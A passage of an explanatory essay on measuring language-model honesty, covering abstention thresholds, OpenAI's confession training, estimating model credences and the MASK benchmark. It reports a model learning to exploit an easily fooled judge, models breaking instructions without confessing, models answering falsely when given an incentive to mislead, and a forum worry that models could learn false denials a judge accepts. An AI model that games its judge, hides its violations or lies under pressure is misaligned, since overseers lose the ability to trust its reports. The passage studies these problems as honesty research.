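Preference ratings also imply a confidence threshold for answering, although nobody states it. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, raters' choices rewarded a flat answer whenever the model had more than about a 16% chance of being right. Stating the threshold lets a developer choose one that suits the task, such as 0% for a pub quiz or 90% for a legal document. The choice changes what the model should say, even though its knowledge stays the same.

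Kalai and colleagues give another reason to state the threshold. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will rank higher when the penalty is large than when it is small, so the ranking depends on information the models were not given. If the threshold is stated, one model could be best at every level. Researchers can also test whether a model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises.

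The rule measures a model's knowledge together with its ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge, but it does not measure honesty separately. A model that answers that Koror is the capital loses 3 points even if it sincerely believes this. The rule also allows only three outcomes, so it leaves out hedges, partly correct answers and differences in how serious errors are. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search may not find the answer.

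### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also reward honesty separately from the quality of an answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward.

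Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and still keep what he gained.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. It reported in its confession that it had tried to follow the instruction and failed. A rater who did not count the words might have accepted the letter.

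OpenAI tested the model on tasks likely to produce bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. The share of violations it did not confess also depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in its main answers, and their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the truth is usually easier than inventing a false account that will convince a judge. If this holds more widely, confessions could avoid part of the problem with human raters, who also reward answers that only look right.

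That assumption may fail for more capable models. A contributor to *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the claim "this is fine" can be as hard to verify as the main answer. A model that could predict which false denials the judge would accept might learn to make them. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it trained the model with relatively little data and computing power.

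Confessions are also a poor way to find out what a model does not know. Almost all the missed violations occurred when the model was confused by its instructions or did not realize it had made a mistake. A model that believes Koror is the capital of Palau would not report that answer as an error.

### Whether these methods measure belief

Any test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs needs a way to identify those beliefs. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three ways of estimating a model's credence, its degree of confidence that something is true. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them.

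Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but any single answer is partly due to chance. A language model produces text by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, so its answer might be 75% one time and 90% the next.

They can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result then depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely words. If A and B are single-word answers, the odds between them are

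odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

Suppose a model can answer only Ngerulmud or Koror, and names Ngerulmud 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Names Ngerulmud | Gives the same answer three times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 26% |
| 1 | 60% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% |

The user chooses the temperature, so it cannot change what the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and not excluding unlikely words. This would remove the distortion, but they say researchers would still need to explain why how often the model gives an answer should match its confidence in that answer.

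The third technique is to read the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes". This is the probability that the model will produce that word, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so researchers would have to add their probabilities to that of "Yes". A reply of "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability, with no obvious way to combine the two. Rewording the question can change all these figures without changing its meaning.

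The argument weakens exact estimates, such as 40%, more than it weakens MASK, which only has to identify the answer a model favours. But the table shows that even the result of a test for three identical replies can depend on the temperature. The two indirect questions help, because a model that just repeats a phrase may not answer them consistently. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they had more settled beliefs. GPT-4o's later admissions also support the benchmark, but less strongly because they are another kind of self-report.

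Someone who doubts that models have beliefs could still accept MASK's results, which show that a model gives one answer when asked neutrally and another when it has an incentive to mislead. Developers would want to know this whether or not the second answer counts as a lie.

### When confidence does not reveal errors

Even a reliable measure of a model's confidence may not show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, the AUC described earlier is usually between .70 and .85, well below the perfect score of 1.

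They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUC of .71, the model could reduce its error rate to 5% only by withholding 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would give only 36 of its 75 right answers. With an AUC of .85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share withheld falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about .95, well above the values they found for questions that depend on knowledge. A model may therefore lack the information it needs to recognize its errors, even if a scoring rule rewards it for doing so.

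Yona and colleagues recommend that models hedge their answers to match their own uncertainty, meaning how likely they are to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Researchers could check this without knowing the correct answer. If a model asked for the capital of Palau answers "It's Ngerulmud" but names Koror in four of the next ten replies, it should have hedged.

This is closer to a test of honesty than abstention scoring is, because a model can pass despite a sincere mistake. It also has the weaknesses of any method based on repeated answers. A model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure place, regardless of how uncertain it is. The researchers acknowledge this risk and call for tests of whether a model's hedges depend on its internal state.

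### The choices that remain

Automated measures still depend on human judgment, because people decide what to measure and how to score it. Suppose the four models from the Palau example gave their answers in each kind of test.

| Answer | MASK | Abstention scoring, 75% threshold | Wording matches uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Koror" (almost certain) | Honest, inaccurate | −3 | Yes |
| "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure" (70%) | Probably no belief | +1 if the grader ignores the hedge | Yes |
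| "It's Ngerulmud" (40%) | Probably no belief | +1 | No |
| "I don't know" (no favoured answer) | No belief | 0 | Yes |

The first column assumes a temperature of 1, at which a model that is 70% sure of its answer and has one alternative would give three identical replies only about 37% of the time. The lucky guess earns a full point under abstention scoring because the penalty works only on average over many questions. A developer who wants an honest model might choose the third test, while one who wants a model that avoids serious errors might choose the second.

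People also decide which questions a benchmark contains. For MASK, contributors had to pass a quiz before they could write pressure prompts, and auditors checked a random 10% of the finished work to keep the error rate below 5%. These checks made the prompts more consistent, but Ren and colleagues still had to decide what counts as lying. They excluded disputed topics and counted only false statements, not misleading omissions. A model that praised a fund's past returns and concealed its risks could therefore get a perfect honesty score.
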